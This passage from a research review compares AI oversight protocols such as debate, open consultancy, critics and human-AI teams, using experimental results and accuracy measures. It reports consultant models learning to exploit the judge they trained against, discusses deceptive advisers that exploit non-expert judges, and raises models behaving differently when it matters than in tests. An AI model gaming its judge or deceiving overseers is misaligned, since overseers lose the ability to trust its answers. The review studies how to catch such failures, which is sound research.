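Arnesen and colleagues made the missing comparisons, again with story questions. Their debaters and consultants were versions of Llama3-8B, a small open model, and the judge was GPT-4-Turbo. The judge initially sided with the consultant 72% of the time, so the researchers trained it on human verdicts to correct this and make its stated confidence more reliable.

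The researchers called the usual baseline single consultancy and added two others. In ensembled consultancy, the judge scores two separate consultancies, one for each answer, and they average the scores. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant sees the other's. The table shows accuracy on 433 questions, averaged over versions of the models saved at different points in training. The last two columns split the questions by whether an early version of the debater picked the right answer when it could choose which side to defend.

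| Protocol | All questions | Model picked the right answer | Model picked the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate leads single consultancy by 9 points, ensembled consultancy by 5, and double consultancy by 2. Weighing the evidence for each side separately therefore accounts for 4 of the 9 points, and reading the two cases together accounts for another 3. This largely supports the objection. It also partly supports Khan, because comparing the cases helped the judge even when the advisers did not respond to each other.

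The remaining 2 points don't seem to come from rebuttals either. Arnesen and colleagues trained another set of models for debates with only one speech per side, delivered simultaneously, so that neither debater could answer the other. Judges were as accurate in these debates as in the two-turn version. The longer transcripts contain passages that look like refutation, but the researchers found little sign that these affected the verdict.

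### Before and after training

Michael et al. and Khan et al. took the models' abilities as given or selected their most persuasive arguments, whereas Arnesen et al. trained the models to win. At each turn, a debater wrote two versions of its speech, and the researchers used the judge's confidence at the end of the debate to estimate which was better. They then trained the model to prefer that version. They trained the consultant in the same way, but to persuade the judge without an opponent. The reward came from the judge's verdicts, so this stage of training did not require known answers.

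Both kinds of training made the models more convincing. The debater's win rate against other saved versions rose from 31% to 67%, and the consultant persuaded the judge in 50% of cases, up from 36%. But only debate training made the judge more accurate, by 4 points (p < 10⁻⁶). Debate's 9-point lead over single consultancy is an average over training, so the lead was probably smaller at the start and larger at the end.

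After training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, although that trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. Arnesen and colleagues then replaced the original judge with an untrained GPT-4o. Win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that the consultants had partly learned to exploit the particular judge they trained against.

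The one-turn experiments separate the effect of training from that of the format. With one speech each and no chance to respond, debate and double consultancy look the same to the judge, so any difference must come from how the models were trained. Before this training, there was no measurable difference in judges' accuracy. From halfway through, judges were more accurate with every saved version of the debater than with any saved version of the consultant. The lead was small, but it was significant for all but the final consultant. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that debate training doesn't reward empty assertions because an opponent makes them look weak.

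However, no one trained a model specifically for double consultancy. The researchers took consultants trained to persuade the judge on their own and showed their speeches in pairs. If they had rewarded each consultant according to how its speech compared with the other side's, the one-turn version would have been debate training. The model should therefore compete against an opposing case during training, even if the two sides never respond to each other.

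Splitting the results by question also supports the case for debate. Its lead over double consultancy was only 0.3 points on questions where the early model picked the right answer, but 3.7 points where it picked the wrong one. The second group is closer to the main worry about oversight, that the adviser is mistaken. However, it contains only about 150 questions, and the model had been trained to defend answers rather than find them, so its choice is only a rough measure of its knowledge.

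Double consultancy also depends on the two advisers holding different answers, one of which is right. Elasky and colleagues dropped that guarantee in a preliminary test on programming problems. Two advisers each wrote their own solution, so both could be wrong, and defended it without seeing the other's. Compared with a single adviser defending its own solution, this setup did not detectably change how well the larger of two judges told right solutions from wrong ones, and it made the smaller judge significantly worse at it.

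## Beating an adviser who chooses its own answer

Open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for the answer it prefers, is a more realistic baseline than an adviser assigned a random side. Michael and colleagues, who introduced the random baseline, noted that a model trained on human feedback may be right more than half the time.

The change can reverse a protocol's result. With random assignment, the gullible judge who is right 95% of the time about true arguments and 30% of the time about false ones scored only 62.5%. If the adviser chooses its own answer and is right 85% of the time, the same judge scores

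0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 85.25%.

A debate that leaves the judge 75% accurate beats the first adviser by 12.5 points and loses to the second by about 10.

The judge adds almost nothing to the 85% accuracy. Over 1,000 questions, the judge rejects 45 of the adviser's 150 wrong answers and about 42 of its 850 right ones, so accepting every answer would have been about as accurate. If the debate judge is 75% accurate on both right and wrong answers, it rejects about 112 of the wrong ones, but also about 212 of the right ones. A protocol can therefore be less accurate than open consultancy while catching more than twice as many of the strong model's mistakes.

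### Why an untrusted adviser might argue for the truth

*Open consultancy*, as Roger originally proposed it, assumes that the model may be trying to mislead people. Developers train the model to pick a side and justify it, and reward it according to the probability the judge then gives that side of being right. To answer a new question, people accept whichever side the trained model picks.

Suppose the best case for the right answer would leave the judge 80% convinced, and the best case for the wrong answer 60%. An adviser trained to be convincing gets more reward for defending the right answer, whatever its motives. If the wrong answer has the more convincing case, the same training teaches the adviser to defend the wrong answer. Roger replies that anyone who knew this was true of a question should decide it at random instead of consulting an AI.

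Khan objected that a non-expert judge may often be in this position, and that a deceptive adviser would exploit that whenever it could choose its side. He accepts open consultancy as the better baseline for AI control, which studies how to use models safely even if they are trying to subvert oversight. But he thinks the main problem in scalable oversight is the judge's lack of expertise.

Roger also describes situations in which open consultancy should beat debate. Suppose true arguments are slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reactions vary so much that the judge of a debate picks the right side only 55% of the time. An adviser who cannot predict those reactions does best by always defending the truth, so its choice is always right. Another example is a problem that requires a long calculation with an unpredictable result. An adviser with an assigned side risks refuting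 itself if it calculates honestly, while one that can choose its side can do the calculation first. Roger gave a 70% probability that his trained version would beat both debate and assigned consultancy on story questions.

Roger also warned that a judge who learns in training that the adviser is usually right may come to trust it completely, and the adviser would then earn the maximum reward whatever it says. He therefore wants the judge to assess each argument as if the adviser had been given its side at random. One of the researchers who had used random assignment replied that supervisors might have to concentrate on cases where the model errs, which would bring the share of right answers back towards 50%.

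Later experiments kept the name but mostly didn't train the adviser. They prompt a model to argue for its answer and score the judge's verdict rather than the adviser's choice. *Confirmation bias* acknowledges that Roger's version would be harder to beat. In an exchange with Kenton and colleagues, Roger said he most wanted to see someone train an adviser to be as convincing as possible, let it choose its side, and check whether it learned to argue for answers it thought were wrong.

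### Letting a debater choose as well

If the consultant may choose its answer, a fair comparison gives a debater the same freedom. Kenton and colleagues call this open debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro defends the answer it would give if asked directly, and an opponent defends the other one. The researchers reused arguments from the consultancies and debates in which sides were assigned. For consultancy, they kept only the cases in which the consultant's assigned answer matched the model's own. For debate, they treated the debater with the model's own answer as the one who had chosen. The model's own answer was right on 88% of the questions with an article, 84% of the text questions without one, and 71% of the questions with images.

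Debate beat assigned consultancy on all these tasks, but it did not consistently beat open consultancy. On questions with an article, judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate. On the others, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in both, and weaker judges did worse in open debate.

The results differ when split by whether the model had chosen correctly. In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to side with the model when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they were much better at rejecting its wrong choices and somewhat worse at accepting its right ones. Right choices were far more common, so the loss of accuracy on them could cancel the larger gain on wrong choices. When the model is right 88% of the time, losing one point of accuracy on its right answers cancels a gain of more than seven points on its wrong ones.

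Kenton and colleagues consider the wrong choices more important for training, because a judge who approves them reinforces the model's existing mistakes. By that standard, open debate did better, although no one trained a model on either set of verdicts. The consultants had also been prompted to defend an assigned answer that happened to match their own, which may differ from how a model would explain a view it had just formed.

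### People checking a model that is usually right

Gabriel Recchia and six colleagues tested open consultancy with human judges in two studies, reported in *Confirmation bias*. They told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Each question had two options, and the questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Few participants could have answered them from their own knowledge.

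In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, talked to GPT-3.5 about them and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four. Half the participants also read a model-written argument for each option before the conversation, much like a debate with one speech per side.

Participants started at 55% accuracy. Those who only talked to the model finished at 69%, significantly below the model's own 75% (p = 0.003). Those who also read both arguments reached 73%, but they did not improve significantly more than the other group. They did better on the questions the model got wrong (p < 0.001), though the researchers had not planned that analysis. This resembles the result from Kenton and colleagues, except that the human judges did not become less accurate when the model was right.

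Across both groups, participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where GPT-3.5's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer from several of its replies. The researchers point out that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at lying.

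The second study gave people more time and let them use the web. It recruited 106 freelancers, who answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, everyone read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Experts later judged that only about 40% of these research questions would send a non-expert in a useful direction.

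Participants with the list scored 73% and those without it 74% (p = 0.19). The study would probably have detected an improvement of about eight points, but it could easily have missed a small one. Among the first 67 participants, the list significantly reduced accuracy, from 74% to 72%. Among the other 39, who earned $15 for each correct answer, the list made no significant difference.

Another ten people did the research without AI help and scored 73%, so it isn't clear that GPT-4's advice helped either. The group was too small to settle this, and individual scores ranged from 50% to 90%. In the main groups, online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when that answer was wrong. The researchers suspect that participants treated any confirmed detail in the explanation as support for its conclusion.

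They knew of no published test in which a protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model. Their tests covered only simple forms of help, and they caution that the results are limited evidence about scalable oversight in general. Neither study included a debate with several turns. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, a group that includes Recchia, have since studied debate in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (2026).

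### A critic who is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues, who used models as judges, report the clearest wins over open consultancy. In their form of debate, a critic decides whether to agree with a proposer's solution, and both then give two rounds of speeches. Open consultancy leaves out the critic, and answer-only judging also leaves out the proposer's defence. The tasks were 976 programming problems, checked with hidden tests, and 120 abstract grid puzzles.

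The proposers were usually right, so a judge could get a respectable accuracy by approving almost everything. Accuracy averages two rates, a_T (the share of right solutions that the judge approves) and a_F (the share of wrong solutions that it rejects), weighted by how common each kind of solution is. Two common alternatives are

balanced accuracy = (a_T + a_F) / 2

Youden's J = a_T + a_F − 1.

Balanced accuracy gives right and wrong solutions equal weight, as assigned consultancy does, but without requiring a model to defend an answer it rejects. Youden's J is the same measure rescaled so that 0 means the verdicts are uninformative and 1 means they are perfect.

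Elasky and colleagues mainly use a fourth measure, macro-F1. For right solutions, precision is the share of approved solutions that really are right, and recall is the share of right solutions that the judge approves. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A second F1 score does the same for the wrong solutions that the judge should reject, and macro-F1 is the average of the two.

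A judge who always agrees with a proposer that is right 60.8% of the time has an accuracy of 60.8%. For right solutions, its precision is 0.608 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 score of 1.216 / 1.608 = 0.756. The judge never rejects anything, so its F1 score for wrong solutions is 0 and its macro-F1 is 0.378. Its balanced accuracy is 50% and its Youden's J is 0.

The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone, and how much debate improved the judge's macro-F1 over open consultancy, in points of 0.01.

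| Task | Debater and judge | Solved alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 (p < 0.001) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 (p = 0.93) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 (p = 0.23) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 (p < 0.001) |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 (p = 0.003) |

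The two failures do not rule out a small benefit, since the experiment could have missed gains of up to about three to five points.

Debate helped only in the three pairs where the critic was clearly better at classifying solutions than a judge who saw only the solution. In those pairs, the judge's macro-F1 after debate was within three points of the critic's. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the weaker Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better, so those judges had little to gain from debate. The debaters in all five pairs were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that advantage alone was not enough for debate to help.

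Elasky and colleagues add a second condition, that the judge must check the critic's claims. They reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict. Judges in the successful pairs had done their own checking in 78% to 100% of these transcripts, depending on the format. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 67% to 82% without a critic and 16% to 31% with one. The weaker Qwen judge also checked less often with a critic. But both conditions held in three pairs and neither held in the other two, so the experiment cannot show whether both are necessary.

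Neither round of speeches made a measurable difference. When the judge saw only the solution and the critic's initial assessment, its macro-F1 in the successful pairs was about the same as after a full debate, and 94% to 99% of its verdicts were identical. Someone who wants a single verdict can therefore save compute by using one critique instead of a full debate. Elasky and colleagues don't extend this conclusion to training, where the speeches might still be useful.

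### A stronger judge or a simpler prompt

Debate's lead over open consultancy also depended on how well the judge performed without a critic. Elasky and colleagues reran the verdicts for the stronger Qwen pair with a larger judge, a simpler prompt, or both. Debate's macro-F1 stayed between 0.833 and 0.847, while open consultancy's ranged from 0.692 to 0.820.

The original prompt told judges to distrust the proposer's defence and check the solution themselves. This seems to have led the smaller judge to reject correct programs, sometimes because of counterexamples it had made up. With the simpler prompt, debate's lead fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable estimate. With the original prompt and a judge as large as the debaters, the lead was 3.3 points. With the simpler prompt and the larger judge, it was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant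 (p = 0.12).

A simpler prompt can lower scores, as it did for the gpt-oss judge, partly because that judge then gave more verdicts in an unreadable format. The researchers did not rerun the puzzles, so they do not know how much of the large gains there depends on the prompt.

### Judging the answer without the argument

A persuasive defence can make the judge worse, so open consultancy is not always the hardest one-sided baseline to beat. Comparing it with answer-only judging shows whether this has happened. The comparison matters most for the three sets of olympiad-style mathematics problems that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post they updated in June. They report that debate beat open consultancy in five of eight combinations of task and models. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 for each combination.

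| Task and models | Debate | Open consultancy | Answer-only judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, Gemini | 0.906 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Puzzles, Claude Opus | 0.773 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Mathematics, stronger Qwen pair | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Mathematics, weaker Qwen pair | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.625 |
| Code, stronger Qwen pair | 0.833 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
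| Code, gpt-oss | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code, weaker Qwen pair | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.729 |

On mathematics problems, all three judges did 7 to 11 points better with the solution alone than after hearing the proposer defend it. Elasky and colleagues read transcripts and found that the defence led judges to wrongly agree with the proposer more often. Some of debate's apparent benefit on these problems therefore came from undoing harm the baseline caused.

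With gpt-oss, this accounts for debate's whole win. Debate leads open consultancy by 6.4 points but trails answer-only judging by 0.4. For the stronger Qwen pair on mathematics, debate's lead shrinks from 15.5 points over open consultancy to 4.9 over answer-only judging. The weaker Qwen pair did 5 points worse with debate than with the solution alone, although comparing debate with open consultancy suggests a small benefit. The other three wins, on puzzles and code, remain at 15 to 19 points.

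Answer-only judging can also be the easier baseline to beat. The proposer's defence helped the Gemini judge by almost 5 points and the stronger Qwen judge by about 3 points on code. To show that a critic adds something, researchers should therefore run both baselines and compare debate with the better one.

Scoring by the final answer also makes the mathematics results less certain. Elasky and colleagues had left mathematics out of the original paper because solutions could reach the right number through an unjustified step. In one example, the critic accepted the claim on which the solution depended. A judge would have had good reason to reject that solution, but scoring by the answer key would count the rejection as an error.

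A faulty answer key can also make debate look worse than it is. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the same researchers found that judges approved 90% of the programs marked wrong after a debate, but 30% in answer-only judging. The researchers traced this to ambiguous instructions and faulty tests, which had marked some reasonable programs as wrong. Their later review found at least one problem in 57% of the tasks.

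### Does macro-F1 favor debate?

Julian Michael questioned the choice of measure in a comment on the post. Debate could appear to beat consultancy simply because judges approve less often under debate, since macro-F1 tends to penalize one-sided verdicts even when judges can't tell right solutions from wrong ones. If half the solutions are right, a judge who approves half of them at random has a macro-F1 of 0.5, while one who approves 90% at random scores 0.40. Michael gave the second figure as 0.18, which overstates the effect, but he was right about its direction.

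Elasky and colleagues accepted the point and tested it on the stronger Qwen pair's programming problems, where 73.7% of solutions were right. The judge approved 86.4% of solutions after consultancy and 79.0% after debate. Judges who approved solutions randomly at those rates would score 0.487 and 0.498, respectively. The difference in approval rates therefore explains about 1 point of debate's 14-point lead.

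We can calculate from the approval rates and macro-F1 scores how often the judge approved right and wrong solutions. The judge approved about 95% of right solutions under both protocols, but debate reduced approval of wrong ones from about 62% to 33%. The table shows how these verdicts score on all four measures, next to a judge who approves everything.

| Measure | Approves everything | Open consultancy | Debate |
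|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74% | 80% | 88% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 67% | 81% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0.34 | 0.62 |

Debate wins on every measure, leading by 8 points in accuracy and 14 in balanced accuracy. The leads differ because wrong solutions were rare. If the proposer had been right 95% of the time and the judge had behaved the same way, debate's lead in accuracy would have been less than 2 points, while its lead in balanced accuracy would not have changed.

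In all five combinations where Elasky and colleagues report a win, debate also beat open consultancy in plain accuracy, by 2.5 to 10.9 points, and the difference in Youden's J was significant. Michael's concern therefore does not explain those wins. But the recalculation covers only open consultancy, so the gpt-oss win on mathematics still disappears when debate is compared with answer-only judging.

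### Does a cooperative critic test oversight?

Michael also doubted that the format counted as debate, since the critic may agree with the proposer. He said "it just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a model that marks the work with some extra steps. He granted that open consultancy may be the more realistic baseline, but thought that scalable oversight research should test models that work against each other.

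Elasky and colleagues agreed that their format was not adversarial. They chose it partly because an opponent who must always object will attack even correct solutions, which could put debate at a disadvantage against open consultancy. A critic who can agree is a sensible design for someone who wants help from models that are trying to be accurate, and the experiments show that it can work.

They are weaker evidence about models that might deceive. The judges' success depended heavily on the critic being right. In the stronger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The questions that fooled the critic were probably harder, which would explain some of the drop. But the researchers say the judge was probably "just rubber stamping", which is less favourable than the paper's account of judges who check the critic's claims. The critic and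 judge also came from the same model family in every pair, so they may share blind spots.

In a zero-sum debate, the critic wins by exposing a false solution, so it has a reason to do so even if it does not care about the truth. A critic that is free to agree needs some other reason to be honest. Elasky and colleagues propose to reward one model and penalize the other when they disagree, give no reward when they agree on a right answer, and penalize both when they agree on a wrong one. On tasks without an answer key, that last penalty would depend on the judge noticing a mistake that neither model pointed out.

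## Matching or beating the strong model

Someone who trusts the strong model and only wants right answers has no use for a judge less accurate than the model, so it seems natural to ask that the judge at least match it. But people often confuse this demand with two others. Let A₀ and A₁ again be the judge's accuracy without and with the protocol, M the strong model's accuracy alone, and E the accuracy of human experts.

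- The judge matches the model if A₁ ≥ M.
- The judge and the model are complementary if A₁ > max(A₀, M), meaning that together they do better than either does alone.
- The judge reaches expert level if A₁ ≥ E.

Matching the model is an achievement only when A₀ is below M, because a judge who starts out better than the model can match it by ignoring it. A complementary pair may still be far below expert level. Once a model is better than the experts, a judge can reach expert level by believing everything the model says.

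### People with a chatbot in 2022

Bowman and colleagues found complementarity in their first trial of sandwiching. Participants chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained as a helpful assistant. One group answered four-option questions from MMLU, a benchmark of school, university and professional exams. The other group answered questions about stories of about 5,000 words from the QuALITY dataset, with five minutes per question. Each person answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it.

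The researchers hired five people per task but excluded one from each group because these two people scored 84% and 89% unaided, well above the model. Sandwiching needs participants who lack something the model has, so there was a reason to exclude them, but this also removed the people the model was least likely to help. Including them would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%.

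| Who answers | Exam questions | Timed stories |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people voting | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

A person with the model beat the model's best result by about 10 points on both tasks. The lead over the model's direct answers was about 18 points, so a claim of complementarity depends on how hard researchers try to get good answers from the model alone. Nobody reached expert level, although the estimates of that level are rough. The 90% figure is a guess at how a committee of experts would do, and the 93.5% figure comes from people who read the stories without a time limit.

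Bowman and colleagues concluded that researchers could usefully study scalable oversight with existing models and question sets, but they did not think that chatting with a model would be enough to oversee more capable ones. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which a real overseer could not do, and they sometimes accepted plausible false claims. On the exam questions where the four-person vote had the highest confidence the scoring allowed (99%), it was right only 81% of the time.

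### What stronger models did to the gain

A reanalysis in *Confirmation bias* suggests that some of the gain on exam questions came from people answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. Participants took an average of 4.5 turns in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. If careful cross-examination had produced the gain, one might expect longer conversations to have led to right answers more often. But harder questions probably also led to longer conversations, so this is weak evidence. On the stories, conversation length made no difference.

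A rough calculation shows that the simple strategy could have been enough. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share k of the exam questions and guesses among four options on the rest. An unaided score of 57.2% then implies

k + (1 − k) / 4 = 0.572, so k ≈ 0.43.

If this person accepts the model's direct answer on the other 57% of questions, the score becomes

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.756.

The calculation gives 75.6%, and the observed score was 75.4%. The match is partly luck, since the calculation assumes that people can tell which questions they can answer, and that the questions they can't answer are no harder for the model than the others.

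On these assumptions, the gain over the model is k(1 − M). With k at 43%, the gain is 18 points when the model is right 57% of the time, 4 points at 90%, and less than 1 point at 98%. The gain shrinks because a more accurate model leaves fewer errors to correct, not because the person has become a worse judge.

Later experiments found small gains or none. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, with more than 420 people on nine sets of questions. On a hard selection of QuALITY questions, the model scored 80.6% and a majority vote of people scored 61.1%. The model scored 98.3% on a set of short factual questions, which the researchers left out of their complementarity tests because there was so little to improve. In *Confirmation bias*, people had little knowledge of their own to add and did slightly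 worse than the model they consulted. The 2022 result comes from a time when an ordinary adult scored the same on exam questions as the model did when answering directly.

### Why teams beat the person and lose to the AI

This problem had already appeared in studies of people working with older kinds of AI. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) lists eight studies in which an AI that explained its recommendations helped people make better decisions, but the people and AI together did not beat the AI alone in any of them. In one study, people correctly classified 51.1% of hotel reviews as genuine or fake on their own and 74.6% with the AI, while the AI alone classified 87.0% correctly.

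Bansal and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 1,626 people, choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Teams now did better than either the person or the AI alone on all three tasks. They did no better with explanations than when they saw only the AI's confidence, because explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

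*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments and measured differences with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. Human-AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the person and the AI was better alone (g = −0.23). Teams did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger of the two (g = −0.54), but beat both when the person was stronger (g = 0.46).

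Newer AI has not changed the overall result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most of the experiments did not test the AI alone.

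Part of the explanation is that someone who follows the AI on some questions and not on others, without knowing when it is more likely to be right, will score between their own accuracy and the AI's. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss another experiment on fake hotel reviews, in which people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73% and the team 69%. A person who followed the AI on a random 78% of the reviews would have done equally well.

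To beat the AI, a person has to choose well when to overrule it. If a_T and a_F are again the judge's accuracy when the model is right and when it is wrong, the judge beats the model only if

(1 − M) × a_F > M × (1 − a_T).

The left side is the share of questions on which the judge corrects the model, and the right side is the share on which the judge spoils a right answer. The condition gets harder to meet as the model gets more accurate. When the model is right 90% of the time, a judge who corrects 45% of its errors and spoils more than 5% of its right answers does worse than the model alone.

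The same researchers repeated the hotel-review experiment with pictures of birds. People scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are better at telling when to trust the AI. This would explain why teams do well where they are least needed for oversight. People can also trust an AI too much or too little. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong readings of mammograms, while other research found that people give too little weight to an AI that is right.

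### Letting the more reliable one decide

One way around this is to stop asking people to check everything. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose complementarity as a goal for amplified oversight, which means using AI to help people supervise AI, even AI that surpasses them. They tested it on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, which raters had to classify as accurate or not. An AI rater with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of people was right 80.6% of the time.

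The researchers kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the human vote otherwise. People then decided only 280 cases, on which they scored 71.3% and the AI 60.5%. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when raters also saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it worked best on these same sentences, which inflates the result a little, but the combined method also beat the AI at a range of other cut-offs.

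This is real complementarity with a model that was better than its judges, but it leaves many errors unchecked. The AI made about 236 mistakes, and only about 111 of them were among the 280 cases that people decided. The AI's confidence was high on the other 125, and no person looked at them. Even perfect human raters would therefore have corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors.

The method also needs a confidence score that separates right answers from wrong ones. Xu and colleagues tried similar rules with GPT-5-mini and raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference far too small for their experiment to detect reliably. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so always choosing the right answer when only one of them had it would have given about 78%. But on questions about detecting deception, the model's confidence was no better than chance at identifying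 its errors.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found more room for improvement but no reliable way to use it. On 3,957 safety-related questions, people scored 62.5% and Anthropic's Sonnet scored 65.3%. Choosing perfectly between the two on each question would have scored 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and helpers. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better source alone.

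People contributed something that a second model could not. On the test questions, always choosing correctly between Sonnet's and Gemini's answers would have scored 74.9%, compared with 78% to 79% for always choosing correctly between people's answers and either model's. The two models tended to make the same mistakes.

### A judge who always believes the model

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues base their case against using judge accuracy as the measure of success partly on a thought experiment called OpenTrust, in which a model chooses its own answer and the judge always believes it. They argue that because current models are already quite truthful, this judge would be more accurate than a weak judge using any real protocol, even though OpenTrust amounts to no oversight.

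How truthful the model looks depends on the questions, because even an honest model is often wrong on harder ones. On a sample of grade-school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, and always did so when the researchers told it which answer was correct. The second result is better evidence of honesty, since it excludes mistakes the model makes through ignorance. However, nothing in the test rewarded the model for deceiving anyone.

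A weak judge does better than OpenTrust, which trusts the model completely, whenever it corrects more answers than it spoils. Jain and colleagues' raters did so on the cases where the AI was unsure, as did the judge in the one pairing where debate helped on Elasky and colleagues' programming problems. But if the model is right well over 90% of the time and the judge is weak, OpenTrust will usually do better.

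The claim that OpenTrust provides no oversight holds up best, since a judge who believes everything catches none of the model's mistakes.

Compare OpenTrust with an invented judge who is right 86% of the time when the model is right and 76% of the time when it is wrong. With a model that is right on 90% of questions, OpenTrust scores 90% and this judge

0.9 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 0.76 = 85%.

Suppose a new version of the model argues for the wrong answer half the time, and the judge handles its arguments equally well. OpenTrust falls to 50%, and the other judge only to 81%. OpenTrust looks better in the first comparison because that comparison assumes the model behaves well. The thought experiment therefore shows that accuracy is not enough, but it doesn't show that we can ignore accuracy.

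### When the judge should have to match the model

Someone who uses a model for advice and wants as many right answers as possible can fairly demand that a protocol be at least as accurate as the model, because checking the model's answers takes time that accepting them would save. *Confirmation bias* urges others to test whether protocols do better than simply deferring to the model.

But the demand assumes that people know how often the model is right on questions like theirs. Researchers know this because they have the answer key, but a person facing a new kind of problem may not. A model might also behave differently when it matters than it did in tests. In either case, people can't count on getting the model's measured accuracy by trusting it instead of using the protocol.

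It also assumes that accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one. On 1,000 questions, the invented judge stops 76 of the model's 100 wrong answers and rejects 126 of its 900 right ones. Despite being 5 points less accurate than the model, the judge is worth having if accepting a wrong answer does more than about 1.7 times (126 / 76) as much harm as rejecting a right one. The ratio of harms could easily be much higher for a program that might delete a company's records.

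Vaccaro and colleagues note that where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, it makes sense to ask only whether the AI helps the person. A judge used to train a model also does not have to be as accurate as the model, so long as its verdicts favour right answers over wrong ones.

### Scoring the cases the model gets wrong

Whatever overall standard researchers choose, they should report a_F separately, because that is where the judge adds something to the model. Shi and colleagues show how much an average can hide. They gave some raters three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short justification. Others worked with Gemini, which split the question into smaller tasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. The table shows, in percentage points, how the accuracy of a three-person vote differed from that of people without help.

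| Help | All questions | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three answers from Sonnet | −0.8 | +7.3 | −16.1 |
| Smaller tasks from Gemini | +2.0 | +11.5 | −14.4 |

Overall accuracy was slightly higher with Gemini's help, but on the questions Gemini got wrong, people were right 21.8% of the time with its help and 36.2% without it. On AI agents' plans that were unsafe, accuracy was 89.7% without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between groups do not prove that the help caused the differences.

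The right comparison for a_F is the unaided judge's accuracy on the same questions. A fixed standard such as 50% would be misleading because questions that are hard for the model tend to be hard for people too. Without help, people scored about 76% on the questions Sonnet got right and 36.7% on those it got wrong.

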